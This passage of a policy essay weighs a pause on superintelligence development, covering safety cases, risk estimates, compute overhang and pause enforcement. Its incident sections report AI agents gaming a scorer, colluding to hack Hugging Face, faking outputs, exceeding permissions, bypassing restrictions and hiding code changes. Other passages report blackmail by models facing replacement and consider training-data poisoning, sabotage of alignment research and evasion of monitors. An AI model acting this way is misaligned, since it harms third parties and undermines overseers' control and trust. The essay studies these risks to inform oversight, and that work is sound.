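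The security incidents of 2026 weaken the essay's case for relying on ordinary safeguards. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These happened even though the companies know more about containing AI models than almost anyone. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could reply that the incidents were failures of computer security, which engineers know how to repair, and that companies learned from them before anything much worse happened. That reply will be convincing if such incidents become rarer as models improve.

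Automated AI research is a more serious problem. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August, long before most other organisations had reorganised around AI. If models can help a few companies develop better models faster, slow adoption elsewhere does little to protect people. The strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is METR's caution about messy tasks. A plateau on those tasks over the next year or two would also favour their view.

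In a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project in November 2025, the two accepted that AI able to match people in all areas would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when such systems will arrive, a question that evidence can settle.

Supporters of a ban also reply that if nobody can build superintelligence, a law against building it would do very little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that enforcement would do more harm than that, because inspectors would have to restrict large computers and powerful models that people use for ordinary purposes. That objection is much stronger against MIRI's low limit on training than against a rule that covers only systems close to superintelligence.

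The view that institutions will take decades to absorb AI is in tension with the other arguments against slowing down. If that is right, a one-year pause in developing stronger models would delay most of the benefits by much less than a year. China having a slightly better model would also matter less, since the country that adopted AI most widely would gain the most.

### Whether a slowdown protects the companies in front

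Safety rules usually cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost a big one. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The EconoTimes article argues that expensive standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It adds that a slowdown could delay stricter legislation, give the leading companies time to recover what they have spent, and give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving. Chatbot subscribers have made a related complaint in an antitrust suit.

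There is already some evidence for the worry about smaller companies. In August 2026 the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not make the rulebook public and that smaller developers were unhappy. A start-up cannot prepare for a review without knowing what reviewers will ask.

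Rules can also give the government too much power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer, which makes "voluntary" review work much like a licence. An official who can delay a model's release can use that power to punish a company whose executives have criticised the president. Amodei's proposed law includes a defined procedure meant to prevent this.

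Those who favour restraint can answer that legislators can exempt small companies, for example by regulating only developers that spend more than a billion dollars a year on computing power, and that the government could pay for the evaluators. A ban on superintelligence would affect the largest companies most, because they are closest to building it. Racing also concentrates power, because very few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and the first to build a controllable superintelligence might become more powerful than any government.

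The charge of self-interest also doesn't show that safety rules are unnecessary. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, just as an established airline may benefit from inspections that a new one struggles to afford. The people who want a ban also include thousands with no stake in any AI company. Self-interest is a better reason to stop the companies from writing the rules than to go without rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) takes a similar position, holding that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI and that it should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

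The accord does badly by that test. No small developer signed it, and its six companies will meet among themselves to update standards that Congress might later turn into law. Anyone who opposes a slowdown because it would entrench the leading companies has reason to oppose the accord too.

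## What present science can show about safety

The auditors the six companies are hiring could not certify that a superintelligence would be safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries support such a claim with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. AI companies have begun to use this method.

### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where a failure can kill many people. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, might claim that the reactor will stay cool if the mains supply fails. That claim depends on smaller ones: the diesel generators will start, they have enough fuel, and floodwater cannot reach them. Each needs its own evidence, such as a record of start-up tests or a study of past floods, and a critic can challenge any of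 them separately. At Fukushima in 2011, the claim about floodwater proved false.

Engineers making a safety case first define the system's boundaries and operating conditions, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. They usually consider harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attack. Both practices cause problems when the system is a superintelligence, because it could invent things that change the operating conditions they defined, and if its goals were wrong, the system itself would be the attacker.

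A safety case for an AI model can rest on inability (the model could not do the harm even if it tried), control (it could, but safeguards would stop it) or alignment (it would not try). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, based on the idea that a model that fails at simplified hacking exercises is unlikely to manage a real attack.

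In 2025 developers could still make a fairly reassuring case for safety. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, so the inability argument no longer works for cyberattacks by the strongest models. For a superintelligence, it would fail for almost every kind of harm. The control argument would require safeguards that hold against a system better than their designers at finding flaws. The case for safety would therefore depend mostly on alignment, where evidence is hardest to get.

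### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI released on 28 September 2026, covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

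The documents should cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment training.** The developer finds and repairs faulty tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** The developer secures both the sandbox and the computers that run it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
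- **Monitoring.** Automatic monitors watch for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, training stops by itself.

A second staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a counter-report that the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

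The counter-report is the best idea here, because people who have worked on a system for months tend to overlook its faults. But everyone with a veto works for the company and stands to lose by using it. The guidelines also describe a good process more than they set a standard of proof. A team could follow every step and still be unable to tell whether a model behaves well because it shares its makers' aims or because it expects a test.

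Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". He also points out that a case about one model's release ignores the chance that somebody steals the model or the methods behind it. He objects to using safety cases to set the pace of development, but they can still be useful for finding out what a company does not know.

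### Tolerated failure rates and estimates of extinction

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. American and European aviation regulators want any single failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours.

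No regulator has set such a figure for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. For AI, there are only experts' guesses about catastrophe.

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey, in late 2023. It invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Oddly, the higher figure was for the narrower question, which asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues)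 cites another result from 2023, that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform people at every task.

Other groups gave lower estimates. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%. Thomas adds that his numbers change from day to day.

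| What the number refers to | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Serious core damage, one reactor | at most 1 in 10,000 a year | US nuclear benchmark |
| Loss of an airliner through one type of failure | about 1 in a billion per flying hour | US and European aviation rules |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | superforecasters, 2022 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | AI specialists, 2022 |
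| Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 5% or 10% | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse | about 40% | Thomas, 2026 |

The nuclear and aviation figures are limits on something that engineers can measure or calculate, so dividing one of these numbers by another does not show that AI is millions of times as dangerous as an airliner. Aviation regulators started from the accident record of the time, which was about one serious accident per million flying hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about a hundred ways to suffer a catastrophic failure and divided the risk of system failure among them, which gives one in a billion per flying hour for each.

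Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by combining the failure rates of parts. If each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. This calculation can be badly wrong because a single flood can disable both generators. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark, though only one of the five was in the United States.

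Nobody can do either calculation for superintelligence, because it has no accident record and nobody knows the parts of the problem well enough to give each a failure rate. An expert who answers "10%" is expressing a degree of belief about something that can happen only once, and the answer includes a guess about how careful people will be. This helps explain how informed people can differ by a factor of more than 200, from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the 90% or more that MIRI's research leaders give.

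Scher and his colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is wholly inconsistent with how governments manage other risks. They are right, and the uncertainty in the estimate does little to weaken their argument. Regulators would not let an airline carry passengers in a new aircraft if it could say only that the chance of a crash was between 0.4% and 90%.

Testing alone cannot prove that an AI system will never fail. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of an AI agent that passes 10,000 tests without leaking confidential data, and distinguishes this result from the much stronger claim that the agent cannot leak. If the tests are independent, 10,000 without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without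 a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the tests, and only if the model did not behave better because it recognised that it was being tested.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The company ran the test without many of the safeguards that protect its products, to see what the models could do.

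The agents worked in separate sandboxes and had no permission to communicate. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task began leaving messages in a shared part of OpenAI's infrastructure, and others found them. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the following days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security alarms did not reveal the activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

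The agents attacked to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had their flags, but had got them by cheating. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that agents recruited others to gather information for the group by ending their own runs early.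 More than 7% of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the investigators saw were obvious trials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents that used the board during the attack joined in, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board, so we don't know how typical that rate is.

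The incident supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. OpenAI wanted agents that solve problems, but they pursued a passing mark by means it would never have approved. OpenAI found in its own review that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded them. The agents also organised themselves without being told to, which makes it less safe to judge a model by watching one copy at a time.

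The incident is much weaker evidence for the claim that wrong goals lead to human extinction. The agents were trying to score well on a test that told them to hack. Some began collecting access and passwords for the group's general use, but Greenblatt's summary gives no sign of a plan against people. The investigators had one week of activity to study, could not run experiments on the model responsible for most of it, and relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. A more capable group of agents with a hidden purpose might have left far less evidence.

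The most damaging detail for a control argument is an ordinary human failure. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn of its significance. Any safety case for the July tests would have included the claim that the agents could not get online, even though someone in the company already had evidence that they could.

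### What Anthropic found in its own models

Each of the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed involved a single copy of Claude taking a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. To test whether Claude attacked only because it thought nothing was real, researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway.

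Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models stuck to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done or worked with other agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

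In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these actions affected real people and organisations. A failure rate of about one run in five is far above what an aviation regulator would accept, although the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions.

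Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers more ordinary work. It describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm and considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. They show that the habit of working around obstacles extends beyond hacking contests, but they cannot show how common it is or whether it would grow or fade in a system much more capable than Claude.

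### How training could fail without anyone noticing

Developers screen their training data, and a safety case might cite that screening as evidence. But if a misaligned model writes training data for its successor and can repeatedly test that data against the screen, it might eventually produce data that passes and still gives the successor bad goals.

Even if each piece of a model's training data looks harmless, a developer cannot infer that the model is safe. The danger would grow as AI did more of the work of building AI, because people would read a smaller share of the data.

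Training corrects a model only if the model's behaviour during training reveals what needs correcting. A system that behaved well to keep its goals, good or bad, from changing would defeat that process. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this danger in more capable systems. Developers can catch this kind of reasoning if the model writes it down, as OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans in July. It is an open question whether a superintelligence would leave its reasoning in readable words.

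### The evidence of progress

Alignment training has removed some bad behaviour that looked alarming a year earlier. The Jerusalem Post reported that in 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a direct conflict between its goals. Anthropic later traced the problem to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's claim that newer models no longer do this at all. If that explanation is right, researchers found the cause of a dangerous behaviour and fixed it, which is the kind of evidence needed to argue that alignment can work.

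Other measurements also improved quickly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's test results, shows that Claude Mythos Preview failed one test of reckless actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a coding test, its rate of destructive behaviour was 18% to 25%, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two of every million responses.

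These gains are large enough to show that alignment training achieves something. Yet Mythos 5, a later model, exceeded its permissions in a fifth of the British runs. Anthropic has also published newer case studies in which models altered records, hid a change to code or coached a person they were working with. Developers appear to be good at removing a fault once they have a test for it. A safety case for superintelligence would need evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

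Safeguards outside the model work better than the July incident might suggest. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Hindsight may make that result look better than it is, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring before the test. Even so, the result is good evidence for a control argument about present models, whose plans are still mostly readable.

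Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could eventually provide evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves or what it says about itself. Anthropic's researchers examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found an internal pattern they called "desperation". According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, the pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. A developer could watch for such a pattern, but finding one cause of bad behaviour does not show that a model has no others.

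AI has also made possible some safety research that people could not do by hand. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as severe as the four already known. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. Such help is most valuable when people can check the answer. They can check a specific transcript or flaw that a model identifies, but they have to trust the model if it finds nothing.

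This work supports Amodei's view that present models are informative test subjects. They plan, cooperate, cheat and sometimes refuse on principle, so researchers can test remedies on them. Developers also build them with the methods they expect to use for stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the decisive change comes when a system can defeat any attempt to correct it, and no present model can do that. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. Drugs that cure mice often fail in people, so mouse experiments are useful but not enough to justify approving a drug.

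### What a regulator would decide today

A regulator who required positive evidence of safety would refuse permission to build a superintelligence, because no developer could offer a sound safety argument based on inability, control or alignment, and because the best-studied models still do things that their makers did not intend or predict. The regulator would refuse even though the evidence of 2026 does not prove that a superintelligence would kill anyone. The same regulator could approve many uses of present models, with monitoring and limited access, because real evidence supports a control argument for those uses.

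Someone who placed the burden of proof on the other side could decide differently. Dean Ball, who expects superintelligence to be less overwhelming than Mowshowitz does, believes that with "even moderate prudence" things will probably go extraordinarily well. The evidence doesn't rule that out, but it is a forecast, and a nuclear regulator would require an analysis of a reactor's cooling system even if the designer were optimistic about it.

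The regulator should give much more weight to successful predictions about new models than to better scores on existing tests, which should not change its mind. Before training each new model, researchers would publish how they expected it to misbehave and why, and outsiders would check whether they were right. A good record over several generations of models, each substantially more capable than the last, would suggest that the researchers understood how training produces goals.

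A trial of detection would also help. One team would secretly train models to have hidden goals, using the strongest AI available to conceal them, and another would try to find every hidden goal by examining the models' behaviour and internal workings. The detection method would have to work on models more capable than those it was developed on and raise few false alarms about models without hidden goals. If it kept failing as models improved, the regulator would have good reason to keep the prohibition in place.

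Some risk would remain even if both trials succeeded, because the first system that people could not correct would still be new. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much risk to tolerate, as nuclear and aviation authorities do, and approve stronger systems in small steps while people could still shut them down.

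## What a pause would gain and what it could make worse

A regulator that refuses permission to build a superintelligence gains time, but this reduces the danger only if people use the time well. Most supporters of a pause would use it for alignment research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith supports trying to gain this time but takes the possible harms seriously. He works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity.

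### What people would do with the time

During a pause, alignment researchers could study how training produces goals and learn to detect hidden ones, and security engineers could improve developers' defenses. Lifland and colleagues think American developers are far from able to keep a hostile government out of their systems, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. If developers slowed their research and sped up their security work, the United States might even have a larger lead by the time models became superhuman.

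Legislators and the public also need time. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post whose author regretted missing the chance to sign the employees' statement in July, warns that such rapid technical progress will strain an already fragile society. Another blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), is more suspicious. It quotes Anthropic saying in June that it wanted an option to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up, and says a pause would suit a company whose revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

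Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment. They would use a pause to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on living brains, because scientists would have to develop the method and the enhanced people would then do the alignment research at the speed of human thought. Emulations of human brains on computers could work much faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on them.

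### Why estimates of the time needed differ

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Much of this difference probably comes from how much of the research each expects AI to do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that solving alignment would take human researchers 20 years. If AI can do 95% of the work 50 times as fast, and people have to do the rest, the job takes about a year and five months. If AI can do only half of the work, it takes just over ten years. In that case, making the AI even faster would hardly help, because nearly all of the ten years is human work.

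Adding more AI researchers may not help much either. In a July report, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. The report, listed in *AI software progress* by the research group Epoch AI, is about research that makes AI more capable, but the same limit should apply to alignment. The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the one before. If it does, a year or two would not be enough, however many copies of Claude took part.

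AI systems that do research also have to be trustworthy. A misaligned model might sabotage the work meant to align its successor, and *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* raises the question of how anyone would know that it had not. If people had to check every result, the human share of the work would grow, and the schedule would be closer to Lifland's than to Amodei's.

The value of a pause also depends on whether safety research can proceed without more capable models. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models. If he is wrong, or once researchers have learned what they can from these models, a freeze on training would also stop the most useful safety work. Carlsmith therefore prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of ability, with a way for developers to earn permission to continue. He does not expect researchers to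 solve the problem permanently during a single long pause.

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept at the end. Lifland and his colleagues give an illustrative case in which AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly, and American safety rules that still kept the country ahead of China would cut this to about 40%. That would be a great reduction, as Amodei hopes, but 40% is not a very small risk. In a similar dispute in the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that even a 15% chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years made Anthropic's racing look crazy. Another put the chance at about 5% and said that even a 50% chance wouldn't change the strategy, because it was better to focus on reducing the risk from 40% to 20%.

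### Compute overhang

Factories may keep making chips during a pause on large training runs. When the pause ended, a developer could use the accumulated chips to train a model far more capable than any before it, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from models in between. This stored-up computing power is usually called a compute overhang.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the computing power of the world's stock of AI chips will grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the stock recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run after a pause used the same share of the stock for the same length of time as the largest run before it, it would be 2.5 times as large after a one-year pause and about 16 times as large after a three-year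 pause.

Now suppose a rule holds chip production at its starting level. When the stock of chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter's sales make up about a fifth of it, so each year of constant production adds a little over four-fifths of the original stock. The first run would be 1.8 times as large after one year and 3.5 times as large after three.

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, faster than the chip stock, partly because developers have trained their models for longer. The table uses that rate to show how many months of normal growth the first run would cover in one step.

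| Chip production during the pause | First run after one year | First run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 times as large (7 months' growth) | 16 times as large (21 months' growth) |
| Stays at its starting level | 1.8 times (4 months) | 3.5 times (9 months) |
| Stops | no larger | no larger |
| For comparison, no pause | 5 times | 125 times |

Even if chip production were not limited, the first training run after a three-year pause would be much smaller than the largest run without a pause. The pause would have delayed runs of the smaller size by about 15 months, or by 27 months if chip production were held level. But without that limit, developers would cover 21 months of growth in a single step, possibly close to the point where models become dangerous.

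The jump could be larger if developers gave the first run a bigger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The jump could also be smaller, because investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could train stronger models on them.

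One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* supposed that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. That is far above the recent trend found by Epoch AI, in which performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, or 3.3-fold over three years. The rest of the sixteenfold growth would come from higher spending, which governments could limit.

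AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a stock of chips produces a jump only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can use the extra computing power well at once. Developers learn from each run how to do a larger one, so part of a run 16 times the size of the last might be wasted. Ending the pause gradually would do more to prevent a jump. If regulators capped the size of runs and doubled the cap every six months, a run 16 times as large would not be legal for two years, and developers could study several models in the meantime.

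A limit on chip production would also slow the rebound after a pause. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a similar time for a major upgrade to a chip factory.

Past technologies give little reason to expect a full catch-up after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports that such jumps are uncommon. Land speed records are a partial example, and the US navy between the world wars is a doubtful one. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because customers would keep buying AI chips during a pause to run existing models, whereas battleships had few other uses.

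The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to limit chips and to end a pause slowly, but a poor reason to rule out a pause. The concern is most serious for a long international agreement, because unused computing power would build up under it. Lifland and his colleagues call this computing power "dry tinder" and have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop it from fueling a very fast race if the agreement collapsed.

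### Research that continues on a small scale

Researchers don't need the largest data centres to find more efficient ways to train a model. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

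Better algorithms would also add to any overhang, and a limit on chips alone would not prevent this. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, then after three years each arithmetic operation would achieve as much as about 23 do today, so even the run listed as "no larger" in the table could produce a much stronger model.

Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, because researchers need many chips to test new algorithms. Regulators could also lower the permitted size of training runs as methods improved. A government determined to enforce such rules at home could deter most researchers, as governments already do with work on chemical weapons.

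Checking on a rival state is much harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite the treaty against such weapons, which had no effective means of verification. A secret AI laboratory could be harder to find than a data centre, and Carlsmith fears that the surveillance needed to rule one out everywhere would be very dangerous. He guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by limiting computing power, but he is much less hopeful about decades. If so, the world could probably enforce the pause Amodei's estimate implies, but perhaps not the one Lifland thinks necessary.

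### Losing ground to less careful developers

If only some developers pause, the others catch up. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that those who refuse to stop may also be the least careful. A law that covers every frontier developer in a country solves most of this problem there, but it does not bind foreign companies.

Lifland and his colleagues estimate that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because its companies would have fewer new American models and methods to copy. American developers could start again if China came close, but the halt would then have used up their lead, leaving them no time to be careful in the final stretch, when they might need it most.

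A halt that bound both countries could weaken the leader too. To get its next model approved, an American developer would have to give international inspectors a safety case, which might reveal its best methods. If some inspectors worked for China, even secretly, those methods could soon reach a Chinese laboratory. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Sharing secrets freely would give up the leader's advantage, and agreeing never to approve new models would leave no safe way to end the pause. He suggests that AI might help with checks that reveal less, or that governments might find more neutral inspectors.

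### Who controls the pause

Whoever decides when AI development may resume has great power. Ordinary regulation limits such power by separating the regulator from the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft from several competing manufacturers but does not build any itself. A national AI regulator could work the same way.

No neutral body has the power to enforce a pause on the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge frontier research into a single international project, or one country might use its military strength to impose the pause on everyone else. Either could leave a small group in charge of both the rules and the most powerful AI. Carlsmith considers this one of the most serious ways a pause could do more harm than good, even if a democracy were in control.

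He also suggests protections such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and setting an end date for their powers. But if all the limits lapsed on the same day, that could release an overhang, so it would be safer for the regulator's powers to expire in stages.

A race could also concentrate power, so the danger from a pause has to be weighed against the danger without one. A temporary limit on training that left existing companies and courts in place seems less threatening than a single world project. A pause of several decades compares less favorably because it would need stronger enforcement for longer.

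### How a pause could wear away

A pause can fail without anyone openly breaking it, because each loophole reduces the real delay. Lifland and his colleagues describe a rule under which companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and its engineers could keep making its existing models cheaper to run afterward.

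Support for a pause may also fade. A new president might reject a predecessor's agreement, a court might strike down the rule, or a government frightened by news of a foreign breakthrough might start racing. If the chance of a major country leaving the agreement were 10% each year, the agreement would have a 73% chance of lasting three years but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty.

The sudden collapse of a pause after many years could be worse than an early collapse, because developers would have more chips and better algorithms by then. Governments could reduce this danger by making lasting safety rules part of the pause from the start. The commenter who warned about one-sided halts similarly argued that a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up institutions that kept reducing risk after it ended.

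### Pausing now or pausing later

A month of delay may be worth more later in development, because future models should be better at alignment research and will show more clearly what dangerous systems are like. For this reason, Bostrom advises hurrying and then pausing briefly near the end. The timing matters most for a country acting alone, which can pause only for as long as its lead lasts.

But anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment has to be able to recognise that moment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he says ought to stop. He first took Amodei's September plan to mean slowing to about 50 km/h. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period in November, he changed the figure to 85.

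Models near the dangerous level would be more useful for the research, but also better at sabotaging it or giving their successors their own goals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause, and that a one-year pause would lower it to 16% if it began now or to 10% if it began later. If developers wait too long and can no longer pause, the risk stays at 20%. Waiting is then better only if the probability of waiting too long is below 60%. If sabotage meant that the later pause lowered the risk only to 15%, that probability would have to be below 20%.

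Governments might miss the chance to pause even if they saw it coming. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, its members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. By the time officials agreed that AI had reached it, developers might already have passed a more dangerous point, or the government might have changed its mind about slowing down.

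Pausing earlier leaves more room for such mistakes and lets inspectors practice while errors still do little harm. It also gives companies time to protect their models before they become much more valuable to thieves. But an early pause may use up public patience and some of the lead over China while AI can still do only part of the research.

In August, the project's members disagreed about whether to start slowing AI development aggressively at once. Some thought this would clearly help, while others expected it to make little difference or help slightly. They all wanted the government and companies to start with moderate limits immediately, so that inspectors would know how to enforce strict ones later. By December, Lifland was calling for a pause as soon as possible.

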